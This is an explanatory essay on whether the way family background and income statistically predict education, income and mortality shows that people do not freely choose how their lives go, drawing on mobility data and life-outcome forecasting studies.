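# Free Will and the Statistical Predictability of Life Outcomes from Family Background and Income

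## The question, the argument and the main terms

Free will is the control that a person must have over their choices for those choices to be up to them. Family background means the circumstances that people grow up in but do not choose, namely their parents' income, education and occupation, and their neighbourhood. Social scientists have collected data on how closely people's schooling and earnings follow their family background. Because family background predicts a good deal about adult life, some people conclude that no one freely chooses whether to improve their life. If they are right, people may deserve less credit for success and less blame for failure than most of us suppose.

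Dana, a hypothetical seventeen-year-old in the United States, has to decide this winter whether to apply to college. Her parents' income is at the 20th percentile, so about four in five families with a child her age have higher incomes. Her grades would probably get her in somewhere. The choice seems open to her as she weighs the debt and thinks about a cousin who dropped out. A statistician who has never met her would see a member of a group with poor odds of attending. Using US tax records, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues found in *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014) that college attendance rises by 6.7 percentage points for every 10 percentile points of parental income, and Dana had no say in what her parents earn. If she lets the deadline pass, one might conclude that her upbringing had settled the matter before she opened the form.

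### The argument in five steps

That temptation rests on an argument, which is easier to examine in numbered steps.

1. Family background and income predict how people's lives go.
2. What background and income predict about a person, they also fix, or very nearly fix, for that person.
3. No one chooses their family background.
4. No one freely chooses what unchosen factors fix.
5. So people do not freely choose whether to improve their lives.

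Tax records and surveys that follow children into adulthood test step 1 by showing how much the odds change with background. Step 2 is a claim about individuals, which researchers test by forecasting single lives and checking the forecasts. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data from children's first nine years to forecast 484 outcomes for them and their families at age 15, and found most of the outcomes hard to predict. Step 3 is true of parents and childhood homes almost by definition, so it is more useful to test how much background causes and how much a person's later efforts can change, using experiments or comparisons within families. Step 4 is a philosophical claim that has to hold up against rival accounts of what control over a choice requires. Step 5 is meant to follow from the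 other steps, but it does not quite follow as the argument stands, because step 1 is about how lives go and step 5 is about what people choose.

Step 3 also needs care because studies often predict a person's later life from that person's own education or income as well as their parents'. People don't choose their parents' income, but their own schooling is partly the result of their earlier decisions, so it is not simply an unchosen factor.

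The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky (2024) is the best-known recent writer to argue along these lines. In *You did it of your own free will?*, an excerpt from his book *Determined*, he describes a university graduation where a member of the grounds crew is emptying the bins behind the families. Sapolsky thinks we all know that the two would trade places if the garbage collector had had the graduate's genes, womb and childhood, with its piano lessons and family game nights, and the graduate had had the garbage collector's past. He describes a person as the sum of "biological and environmental luck", and includes parents' socioeconomic status among the things that no one gets to decide.

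This resembles the five steps, but it is a different argument. Sapolsky swaps every factor over which the two people had no control, including fetal environment and hormones. A study of parental income compares people on one factor or a few dozen, and it doesn't show that the graduate and the garbage collector would trade places if only their parents' incomes were swapped. The review of *Determined* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the related point that Sapolsky's determinism is a metaphysical thesis rather than a claim about what anyone can predict. His argument therefore doesn't depend on steps 1 and 2. It would be unaffected if parental income predicted nothing, and it implies that a millionaire's daughter is exactly as unfree as Dana. Anyone who starts from income statistics and ends with Sapolsky's conclusion has switched arguments, usually at the word "fix" in step 2.

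### Free will, determinism and the main positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common, compatible answers to what it would take for the decision to be up to Dana. One is that she could have chosen otherwise, or at least refrained from choosing as she did. The other is that she is the source of the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether free will requires both, and about what each means.

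Many philosophers approach free will through moral responsibility. It seems unfair to blame someone for an act that was not up to them, so the control that matters is the control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. "Deserve" here has a strong sense that Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. In this sense, a person deserves blame just because they did something they knew was wrong, and not because blaming them would have good effects, such as deterring others.

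Determinism is the thesis that the complete past, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that even the state of the whole solar system a month ago would not be enough to fix what a woman does tonight, since light from a distant star may catch her eye and keep her outdoors. A file containing Dana's parents' tax returns covers only a very small piece of the past. Correlations also don't measure degrees of determinism. A correlation of 0.3 between parental income and adult income does not mean that the world is 30% deterministic.

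Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The ancient Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held a version of it. He believed that every human choice has determining causes, but that an action is still up to you when it comes from your own choice, based on how you see the options, and not from outside compulsion. To judge whether Dana is free, a compatibilist asks how she reached her decision and whether she would have decided differently if she had seen good reason to.

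Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, roughly because our acts would then follow from the remote past and laws of nature, which no one controls. Incompatibilists who believe people have free will are called libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here), and they must hold that determinism is false. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, defines libertarianism as the belief that some fraction of human behaviour is uncaused. Many libertarians would object to that wording. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, for example, held that a free choice is caused by the person who makes it.

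Free will scepticism is the view that no one has the free will needed to deserve praise or blame, whether or not determinism is true. A sceptic can accept that some events happen by chance but argue that chance gives a person no more control than necessity does. A sceptic can also accept that people deliberate and that their deliberation affects what they do.

In late 2020 a survey asked philosophers who publish in English about free will, and 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited completed it. Among those who answered the question on free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarianism and 11% towards there being no free will, while another 11% gave some other answer. Among non-religious philosophers, the libertarian share drops to 8%, with compatibilism at 68% and the denial of free will at 14%. The response rate was low, and a majority view among philosophers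 would not settle the question anyway. The results still bear on step 4, because most of those who answered accepted or leaned towards a view on which a choice with unchosen causes can be free, although people often treat it as obvious that it cannot.

### Predictability and determinism

Predictability is how accurately someone can forecast an outcome from stated information. It depends on that information, so Dana's mother can probably forecast Dana's decision better than the tax office can. Determinism is a claim about the world, and whether it is true does not depend on what anyone knows.

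Determinism and predictability can each occur without the other. On an idealised billiard table with no friction and a round obstacle in the middle, a ball's starting position and direction fix its whole path, so the system is deterministic. But it is also what mathematicians call chaotic, because each collision with the curved obstacle magnifies small differences. After several collisions, two balls that set off on almost the same line are far apart, so a forecaster who measured the starting direction with a tiny error would soon do no better than guessing.

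Radium is an example of the reverse. Most physicists hold that even the fullest possible description of a radium atom leaves open when it will decay, and quantum mechanics gives only the probability that it will decay within a given time. Yet physicists can predict and check half-lives, the time it takes for half of a large sample to decay, to many decimal places. Quantum mechanics also has deterministic interpretations, including one that David Bohm published in 1952, which for a large class of cases gives the same experimental predictions as the standard theory. Whichever interpretation is right, precise regularity in a large sample is compatible with no single atom having a fixed decay time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for human forecasters, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

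A poor forecast of Dana's life would not show that her choices are undetermined, since they could be determined but hard to predict, like the billiard ball's motion. Even if the same share of poor students went to college every year, her own decision could still be undetermined, like the atom's behavior.

Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this. If the world is deterministic and Dana goes to college, she gets there by filling in the application form, and she would not have got there if she had left it blank. She would therefore be wrong to conclude that applying is pointless because the outcome is already determined.

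### Choices and outcomes

Applying to college is a choice, while graduating and earning a good salary are outcomes that also depend on people other than Dana, such as admissions officers, financial aid staff and the employers hiring four years later. Two students can make the same decision for the same reasons and have very different outcomes. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will concludes that it is plausible to locate responsibility mainly in our choices, because success depends partly on factors wholly beyond our control.

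Most of the evidence on family background concerns outcomes, so it is weaker evidence about choice than it first appears. A gap in earnings between rich and poor children could arise because the poor children chose differently, but it could equally arise because they made the same choices and got less for them. Chetty and colleagues note that children of wealthy parents may choose not to work, or may take lower-paid jobs, so their incomes understate the opportunities they had.

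Background may still affect what a person is able to choose. A person can be free to act on a choice but unable to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Luke, whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he cannot choose to go outside, although he would go if he did choose to. Likewise, any student is allowed to apply, but a particular student may be unable to choose to, given what she knows and what she has learned to expect. Few people would put Dana in Luke's position, but the possibility has to be examined.

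### Four statistical terms

The rank slope is the number of percentile points by which a child's expected adult income rank rises for each percentile point increase in the parents' income rank. Chetty and colleagues estimated it at 0.341 for Americans born in the early 1980s, whose incomes they measured at about age 30. At that slope, children of parents at the 80th percentile are expected to rank about 20 percentile points higher than children of parents at the 20th (60 times 0.341). This is a difference between averages, and many children in both groups can still end up far from their group's average.

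R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a prediction accounts for. It is 1 when every prediction is exactly right and 0 when the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone. Cantrell and colleagues point out that it can be negative when researchers test a model on people whose data they did not use to build it, because a bad model can do worse than the average. For income ranks, the rank slope equals the correlation between parents' and children's ranks. When a straight line predicts children's ranks from parents' ranks alone, R-squared is the square of that correlation, so a rank slope of 0.341 gives an R-squared of about 0.12.

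Unexplained variation is the difference between people that the measured predictors do not account for. In this example it is the other 88% of the variation in children's ranks. It includes whatever people's own decisions contribute, along with unmeasured parts of their childhood, errors in the data and luck, and the figure alone does not show how much each contributes.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the group someone assigns a person to. Dana belongs to many groups, so she has many base rates. For example, among children of parents in the poorest fifth, 4.4% of those who grew up in Charlotte reached the richest fifth as adults, compared with 12.9% in San Jose. A forecaster who also knew Dana's grades would put her in a narrower group and get another base rate.

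## How far background, education and income shift the odds

The most complete American figures come from tax records on almost ten million people born between 1980 and 1982. Chetty and colleagues divided the parents into fifths by family income, did the same for the children at about age 30, and counted how many children from each parental fifth reached each fifth of their own generation.

| Child's income at about 30 | Parents in poorest fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Richest fifth |
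|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth | 7.5% | 12.3% | 18.3% | 25.4% | 36.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 12.3% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Middle fifth | 18.4% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 17.0% |
| Second fifth | 28.0% | 24.2% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Poorest fifth | 33.7% | 24.2% | 17.8% | 13.4% | 10.9% |

If parents' income made no difference, every figure in the table would be 20%. A child from the richest fifth is almost five times as likely to reach the top fifth as a child from the poorest. But two-thirds of children from the poorest fifth move up to a higher one, and about one in nine from the richest fifth fall to the bottom fifth. Children from the middle fifth end up spread almost evenly across all five.

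Children's education is more closely related to their parents' income than their own adult income is. Of the people in these records, 58.9% enrolled in college between the ages of 18 and 21. Enrolment rises almost linearly with parental rank, so the slope given earlier implies rates of about 32% for children of parents at the 10th percentile, 39% at the 20th, which is Dana's percentile, and 86% at the 90th. The share of women who gave birth as teenagers falls by 3 percentage points for every 10 percentile points of parental income, which implies roughly 28% of women from the 10th percentile and 4% from the 90th.

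People's own education and income are also linked to large differences later in life. In 2024 the typical full-time American worker with a bachelor's degree earned about two-thirds more per week than one with only a high school diploma, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Case and Deaton (2023), in *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults with and without a BA*, found that adult life expectancy in 2021 was 8.5 years higher for people with a bachelor's degree than for those without one, a gap the pandemic had widened. Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States*, found that the richest 1% of 40-year-olds could expect to live longer than the poorest 1%, by 14.6 years for men and 10.1 for women.

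These last figures are weaker evidence about unchosen starting points, because they group people by their own education and income. Illness can also lower a person's income, so some of the gap may reflect the effect of health on income. In *Changing Opportunity* (2026), Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues instead grouped people by their parents' income. They found that among white Americans born between 1978 and 1992, the gap in death rates between those from richer and poorer families grew, along with the gaps in test scores, education and earnings.

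### Why one year of income understates the link

A family's income in a single year is an imprecise measure of its usual income. A surgeon who takes a year of unpaid leave looks poor in that year's records, and if her children go on to earn well, they appear upwardly mobile. These random swings pull the estimated slope towards zero. In the simplest case, if a fifth of the variation in one year's parental income is temporary, the estimate will be a fifth too low. Averaging over several years removes much of this error. The rank slope in the tax records is 0.320 with one year of parental income, 0.341 with five years and 0.350 with fifteen.

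The correction is larger in surveys, where people misreport their incomes, and for the intergenerational elasticity, the older measure that most economists used. The elasticity is the percentage by which a child's expected income rises for each 1% rise in the parents' income. Chetty and colleagues cite a 1992 estimate by Gary Solon that rose from 0.3 to 0.4 when he replaced one year of income with a five-year average. His data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968.

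Measuring the children's incomes raises a different problem, because the result depends on how old they are. Mello, Nybom and Stuhler (2025), in *A Lifecycle Estimator of Intergenerational Income Mobility*, followed Swedish men through nearly their whole careers. Among college-educated men, the sons of fathers in the top quarter of incomes earned less in their mid-twenties than the sons of fathers in the bottom quarter, but by about age 40 they earned around 40% more. Using only early incomes therefore understates the Swedish elasticity, which is 0.05 when the sons' incomes stop at age 27 and 0.25 with lifetime incomes. In the American survey it rises from 0.24, using incomes between ages 22 and 27, to 0.43.

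Some estimates are higher still. Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures*, used the same American survey and filled in missing incomes for both generations, predicting them from each person's characteristics and the incomes of similar people at other ages. He found an average elasticity of 0.64, compared with 0.43 using the usual three-year averages around mid-life. The method assumes that people with missing incomes don't earn systematically more or less than others with the same recorded characteristics. The Archbridge Institute (2017) averaged up to 15 years of income around age 40 and reported a rank association of 0.50 to 0.55 for family income, well above the 0.34 from the tax records.

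Economists haven't settled which figure is right. Chetty and colleagues found that their rank slope barely moved when they added more years of parental income or looked at children past the age of 30. They suspect that some of the higher estimates are too high because researchers imputed missing incomes from race and education, which tends to exaggerate the link. They also found that the elasticity depends heavily on how people with no income are treated. About 17% of children from the poorest families had no recorded income as adults, compared with 3% from the richest. The elasticity is 0.344 if such people are left out and 0.618 if each is counted as earning one dollar. Ranks avoid this problem because people with no income are placed at the bottom. On this evidence, the American rank slope could reasonably be anywhere from 0.34 to about 0.55.

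### What siblings share

Parental income is only one part of family background. A sibling correlation captures much more of it, because it measures how alike brothers and sisters turn out, whatever the reason. A value of 0 means that siblings are no more alike than strangers of the same age, and a value of 1 means that they all have the same outcome. A sibling correlation of 0.45 in income means that 45% of the variation in income is between families and 55% is between children of the same family.

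Chicago Fed research in the United States put the correlation in family income at 0.45 for sisters and almost exactly the same for brothers. *What similarities between siblings tell us about inequality in the U.S* attributes about half of earnings inequality to family and community influences in childhood. Parents' income rank alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in children's ranks if the slope relating the two is 0.34, and about 30% if it is 0.55. So a good deal of what siblings share does not show up in their parents' income.

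Siblings share parents, a home, usually a neighbourhood and some of their genes. They differ in their other genes, their birth order and some of their teachers, and their parents may treat them differently. No one chooses these things either, so the remaining 55% doesn't measure what people did for themselves. A sibling correlation can also include siblings' influence on each other, as when a younger sister applies to college because her brother went.

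Sibling correlations in education are of a similar size. Anderson, Präg and colleagues (2024), in *The Total Effect of Social Origins on Educational Attainment*, collected the available estimates for 18 countries and found an average of 0.46, with lower figures in the Nordic countries. *Sibling Correlations in Schooling around the World* (2025) covers 94 countries, many of them poorer, and reports that factors siblings share account for at least 51% of the inequality in schooling on average. In Swedish register data, *Do sibling correlations in skills, schooling, and earnings vary by socioeconomic background?* (2025) found that siblings generally resemble each other more when their parents have lower social status.

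### How large gaps go with weak forecasts

The rank slope gives a forecast of one person's income rank. The average rank is 50, and parents at the 10th percentile are 40 points below it. With a slope of 0.34, their children's expected rank is 50 − (0.34 × 40), or about 36. For children of parents at the 90th percentile, it is about 64. The gap between the two is more than a quarter of the income ladder.

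A forecaster who knows nothing about anyone's parents has to guess a rank of 50 for everybody. The typical error (the standard deviation) is then 100 divided by the square root of 12, or about 29 points. Knowing the parents' ranks, with an R-squared of 0.12, multiplies that error by the square root of 0.88, which reduces it to about 27 points. Dana's expected rank is 40, so one typical error either way covers the 13th to the 67th percentile.

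The higher estimates make little difference. With a slope of 0.55, the two expected ranks are 28 and 72, R-squared is about 0.30 and the typical error is 24 points. If a forecaster knew everything that siblings share, and this accounted for 45% of the variation in ranks, the typical error would still be about 21 points.

The table of fifths shows the same pattern without a formula. If we pair a random person from the poorest fifth of families with one from the richest fifth, the person from the richer family ends up in a higher fifth in 67% of pairs. Both end up in the same fifth in 16% of pairs, and the person from the poorer family ends up higher in 17%.

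Yes-or-no outcomes work in a similar way. Suppose half of all children have a 70% chance of getting a degree and the other half have a 20% chance. Most people would call that a very unequal society. Overall, 45% of children get a degree, so the variance is 0.45 times 0.55, or 0.2475. Each group's chance is 0.25 away from the overall rate, so group membership accounts for 0.25 squared, or 0.0625, of that variance. The R-squared is therefore 0.0625 divided by 0.2475, or about 0.25. A forecaster who predicts a degree for everyone in the first group and no one in the second will be right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for someone who predicts that no one will get a degree.

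R-squared can be even smaller for rarer outcomes. In the American table, the chance of reaching the richest fifth rises from 7.5% for children of the poorest fifth to 36.5% for children of the richest. Yet parents' income fifth explains only about 6.5% of the variation in who reaches the richest fifth, because most children from every fifth, including the richest, do not reach it.

Background can matter a lot even when R-squared is low. R-squared is low because people differ widely within every group, and it doesn't measure how much worse a person's odds are in the disadvantaged group. In the degree example, R-squared is 0.25, but 1,000 children from the disadvantaged half will earn 200 degrees, 500 fewer than the 700 earned by 1,000 children from the other half.

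The opposite mistake is to treat the size of the gap as a measure of how far background fixes each person's life. This mistake occurs in step 2 of the argument, which goes from what background predicts to what it fixes. A child with a 20% chance of getting a degree is at a serious disadvantage, but one in five such children gets one. Parental income alone therefore falls far short of fixing how a particular child's life will go. Researchers have used much richer data to test whether a longer list of facts about the child would do better.

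### Differences between places and generations

The link between parents' and children's income ranks varies by country. Chetty and colleagues compare the American rank slope of 0.34 with 0.180 for Denmark and 0.174 for Canada. A child from the poorest fifth had a 7.5% chance of reaching the richest fifth in the United States, 11.7% in Denmark and 13.4% in Canada. The comparison slightly overstates the other two countries' advantage. The Danish figures use children's individual incomes rather than household incomes, and the American slope measured that way is 0.287. The Canadian data cover only men born in the 1960s. Denmark's slope is still clearly lower, but ranks within each country can't show whether poor Danish children end up with more money than poor American ones.

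The range is much larger in comparisons that cover more countries. In *Global estimates of opportunity and mobility*, Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues (2026) used household surveys from 72 countries to estimate the share of income inequality associated with unequal opportunities. The share ranges from 18.9% in Denmark to 76.7% in South Africa, and is 41.6% in the United States. These estimates reflect more than parental income, so they are not comparable with the R-squared of 0.12. In *Intergenerational Income Mobility around the World*, Muñoz Saavedra and Van der Weide found across 87 countries that mobility tends to be lower where incomes are more unequal.

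How mobile a country appears relative to others can depend on the measure used. *Analyzing the different conceptual dimensions of intergenerational income elasticity* (2026) reports similar elasticities for the United States and the United Kingdom but more movement between income ranks in the United States. The elasticity also reflects how unequal incomes are, and the greater inequality of American incomes raises the American elasticity to near the British level.

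Within the United States, children whose parents were at the 25th income percentile reached an average rank of 35.8 if they grew up around Charlotte, North Carolina, and 46.2 if they grew up around Salt Lake City. Charlotte later moved up from the bottom. Opportunity Insights' *Changing Opportunity* (2024), a summary of research by Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, compares people born in 1978 with people born in 1992. Adult incomes of children from low-income families rose by 5.0% in Charlotte, but fell by an average of 4.2% nationally and by 12.7% in Philadelphia.

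In the same comparison, the class gap among white Americans grew. The difference in average household income at age 27 between those from families at the 75th and 25th income percentiles rose by 28%, from $10,383 to $13,202. Among people from low-income families, the gap between white and Black Americans shrank by 27%, from $12,994 to $9,521. Black children born into the poorest fifth were 14.7 percentage points more likely than white children to stay there in the 1978 group, and 4.1 points more likely in the 1992 group. Their chances of reaching the richest fifth did not change. Incomes grow faster after the twenties for people from richer families, so figures taken at 27 probably understate the class gap in both groups.

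Studies of long-run trends in mobility partly conflict. Jácome, Kuziemko and Naidu (2024) found that American mobility increased between people born in the 1910s and those born in the 1940s, and that about half of the increase came from narrowing income gaps between Black and white Americans. Davis and Mazumder (2026) found that mobility then fell sharply, with the rank slope rising from 0.25 for people born around 1950 to 0.36 for those born around 1960. Mello and colleagues, by contrast, found no major change between people born in the 1950s and those born in the 1980s. However, they had data on only about 5,000 people, and they note that their survey covers the earliest of these birth years poorly, so it could easily have missed the rise in the slope. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Mobility*, also describe fairly steady mobility for people born from 1971 to 1993, with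 children of the poorest 1% ending up about 30 percentile points below children of the richest 1%. A national average can stay steady despite local changes like those in Charlotte and Philadelphia.

The slope is therefore hard to read as a fixed fact about how far people can choose their lives, because that would mean Americans born in 1960 had noticeably less power of choice than those born ten years earlier. Davis and Mazumder point to more ordinary causes of the steeper slope, such as the rising financial return to schooling. When that return rises, the incomes of graduates and non-graduates move further apart, and so do the incomes of children from rich and poor families. This raises the slope even if every young person makes the same decision about college as before.

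The variation doesn't prove that people choose freely, either. Growing up in Charlotte or Copenhagen may shape what people decide as well as what their decisions earn them, and someone who thinks surroundings determine our choices would expect different surroundings to produce different results. The variation does show that one country's slope at one time can't be treated as a constant that applies to everybody. Dana was born nearly thirty years after the people in the tax records, so even her expected rank of 40 depends on the assumption that the link between parents' and children's incomes will be about as strong for her generation as it was for theirs.

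## How well a single life can be forecast

A forecaster who knows only the parents' income will typically miss an American's income rank by about 27 percentile points, which is little better than the 29-point miss from guessing the middle for everyone. A forecaster with thousands of facts about a child might do much better. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, a forecasting competition that ran in 2017.

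The competition used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had questioned the parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or had taken part in job training. Competitors could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

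None of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries predicted any of the six outcomes accurately. The best R-squared was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, an R-squared of 0.2 reduces the typical error by about 11%, and an R-squared of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. The winning entries were only slightly better than a simple model that used the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9.

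The teams used very different methods but made much the same mistakes. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. All the teams did badly on the same few children, mainly those with unusually high or low grades. For eviction, the large errors were for the families who had been evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. A model could therefore get most families right by giving everyone a low probability of eviction.

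### How researchers score a forecast

A model with thousands of variables can fit the people it learned from almost perfectly, because some of the variables will match their outcomes by coincidence. Researchers therefore hold some people back while they build the model, and then score its predictions for those people:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the training average)

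Suppose the average grade in the training data is 3.0, and four held-out students have grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Guessing 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, for a total of 2.5. A model instead predicts 2.6, 3.3, 2.7 and 3.4. Its predictions are on the correct side of the average for the weakest and strongest students and on the wrong side for the other two, and its squared errors total 2.0. Its R-squared is 1 − 2.0/2.5, or 0.2, about the same as the best entry for grades in the Challenge.

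### From six outcomes to 484

Six outcomes are not many, and the organisers might have happened to pick hard ones. Cantrell and colleagues used the same study to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. They divided the families into five groups, used four to build the models and pick the best one, scored that model on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been used for scoring. Picking and scoring a model on the same families would have favoured models that were merely lucky.

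The median R-squared was 0.03, which makes the typical error about 1.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, as the table shows. The last column gives the score of a model that uses only one variable from the child's first nine years.

| Outcome when the child is 15 | R-squared, best of thousands of models | R-squared, one-variable model |
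|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Caregiver's household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Child gets free or reduced-price school lunch | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Height is the only outcome in the table that the complex model predicts much better, and two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, are enough to match it. For the median outcome, the thousands of models improved on the one-variable model by only 0.01.

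The figure of 0.53 for household income measures how well a family's earlier circumstances predict the caregiver's income six years later. Adults' incomes tend to persist, so a forecaster can do fairly well by assuming that this year's income will resemble an earlier one. A nine-year-old has no earnings or college record on which to base such a forecast. The 0.53 therefore doesn't show how far a poor childhood determines what the child will earn, so it doesn't support step 2 of the argument, the claim that background fixes what it predicts.

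The same contrast appears across the whole set of outcomes, with a median R-squared of 0.11 for those that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. One likely reason is that interviewers had asked the parents many of the same questions in earlier years, but had not asked the children about topics such as dating when they were nine. This can't be the full explanation, because parents' outcomes were still more predictable when Cantrell and colleagues looked separately at outcomes with and without an earlier measurement. Adult lives may also be more settled than teenage ones, although the study's design can't confirm this.

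Composite measures, which combine the answers to several questions, were also somewhat more predictable than other outcomes, with a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Chance has less effect on an average of several answers than on any single answer.

These results are limited to about 2,100 families in one study, and they concern teenagers, while the argument is mostly about adult incomes. Cantrell and colleagues also used standard methods and did not test some newer ones. Still, they report that other studies typically find low predictability too, though it varies by outcome and dataset. Their examples include Zheng and Cheng's 2025 work on social rigidity across and within generations, and a 2026 study by Badolato and colleagues on the limits of predicting how long individual Americans will live.

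*Measuring Family (Dis)Advantage* (de Vries, 2025) linked 1.7 million Dutch children to detailed records on their parents, aunts and uncles. These records together explained 58% more of the variation in the children's adult incomes than parental income alone, a large proportional gain from a low starting point. If the American R-squared of 0.12 rose by the same proportion, it would reach 0.19, and the typical error in predicting a person's income rank would fall from about 27 points to 26.

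Countries may also differ in how well people's starting points predict their lives. In *Rags or Riches?* (2026), Hastings and Parolin compared five high-income countries and found that this predictability reflects an aspect of inequality that traditional measures of mobility and opportunity do not fully capture.

### Births and deaths in national registers

A survey of a few thousand families may be too small for a model to learn much from. The Netherlands and Denmark keep linked records on their entire populations, so researchers there can test whether far more data would improve its forecasts.

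*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers used information up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used government records on about 4 million people, covering income, work, education, housing and family ties. Others used a survey that also covered health, personality, values and whether people intended to have children, but only 987 people in its training data had a known outcome.

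The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines two proportions: the share of people predicted to have a child who did, and the share of people who had a child who were predicted to. F1 is 1 when both are perfect and low when either is low. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. When the best survey model predicted a birth, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed a third of the people who had a child.

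That comparison makes the survey model look better than it was, because 22% of the survey sample had a child compared with 15% of the population, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After the researchers adjusted the survey data to match the population, the model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model's errors were smaller. Roughly a thousand survey responses were therefore at least as useful as records on 4 million people. More records would not have helped much, since the register model improved little after the first 100,000.

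Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they intended. A model that used only their stated intentions scored 0.64, while one that used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25. Most of the competitors' survey models did not beat the intentions-only model, and two of the strongest performed substantially worse when the researchers removed intentions from them.

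Sivak and colleagues also estimated how far chance limits such forecasts. They simulated a population in which everyone's age, partnership and intentions were known and nobody changed their mind, so the only uncertainty came from luck in conceiving, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. The best possible survey score was then between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Biological chance therefore accounts for part of the shortfall. The rest comes from imperfect data and methods or from other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

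The Danish work seems more favourable to step 2. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their model, life2vec, is based on the design of language models and treats a person's job and hospital records as a sequence of events, like words in a text. They trained it on records from 2008 to 2015 and used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that it was more than 78% accurate.

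The 78% figure is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model correctly identifies. It is not the share of all predictions that were right. Most people in this age group survive four years, so if 2% of them die, someone who predicts that everyone will live is right 98% of the time. That person's balanced accuracy is only 50%, because they identify every survival but no deaths. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives balanced accuracies of 78.8% for life2vec, 63.9% for a simple statistical model, and 55.5% for the life tables that insurers use.

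The life2vec model is clearly better than the life tables, but its F1 score is only 0.44. Its balanced accuracy of 78.8% means it identified at least 58% of the deaths. Together, the two scores imply that at most about 36% of the people it marked as likely to die did so. The deaths it rated least likely included two accidents, a brain cancer and a heart attack. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke, told Scientific American that she would not quit her job because of one of its predictions.

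The model also uses extensive data on people's adult lives. A 60-year-old's hospital diagnoses and career are much closer to the outcome than her family's income when she was a child. So even a perfect score on this task would not show that her childhood had fixed the date of her death.

### Where the errors come from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

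Expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction for such a group and the group's true average. Suppose two students have exactly the same records, but one gets a grade of 2.5 and the other 3.5. The best single prediction for both is 3.0, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25. If the model predicts 2.8, its learning error of 0.2 adds 0.2 squared, or 0.04, for a total of 0.29. A better model could remove the 0.04, but reducing the 0.25 would require information that distinguishes the two students.

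To find out why some predictions failed, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study, including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the winning model predicted. In some cases the decisive event happened after the model's last data were collected. Bella's childhood looked stable until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She eventually dropped out of high school. Charles was attending an online school, and during the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother stopped letting him use the basement.

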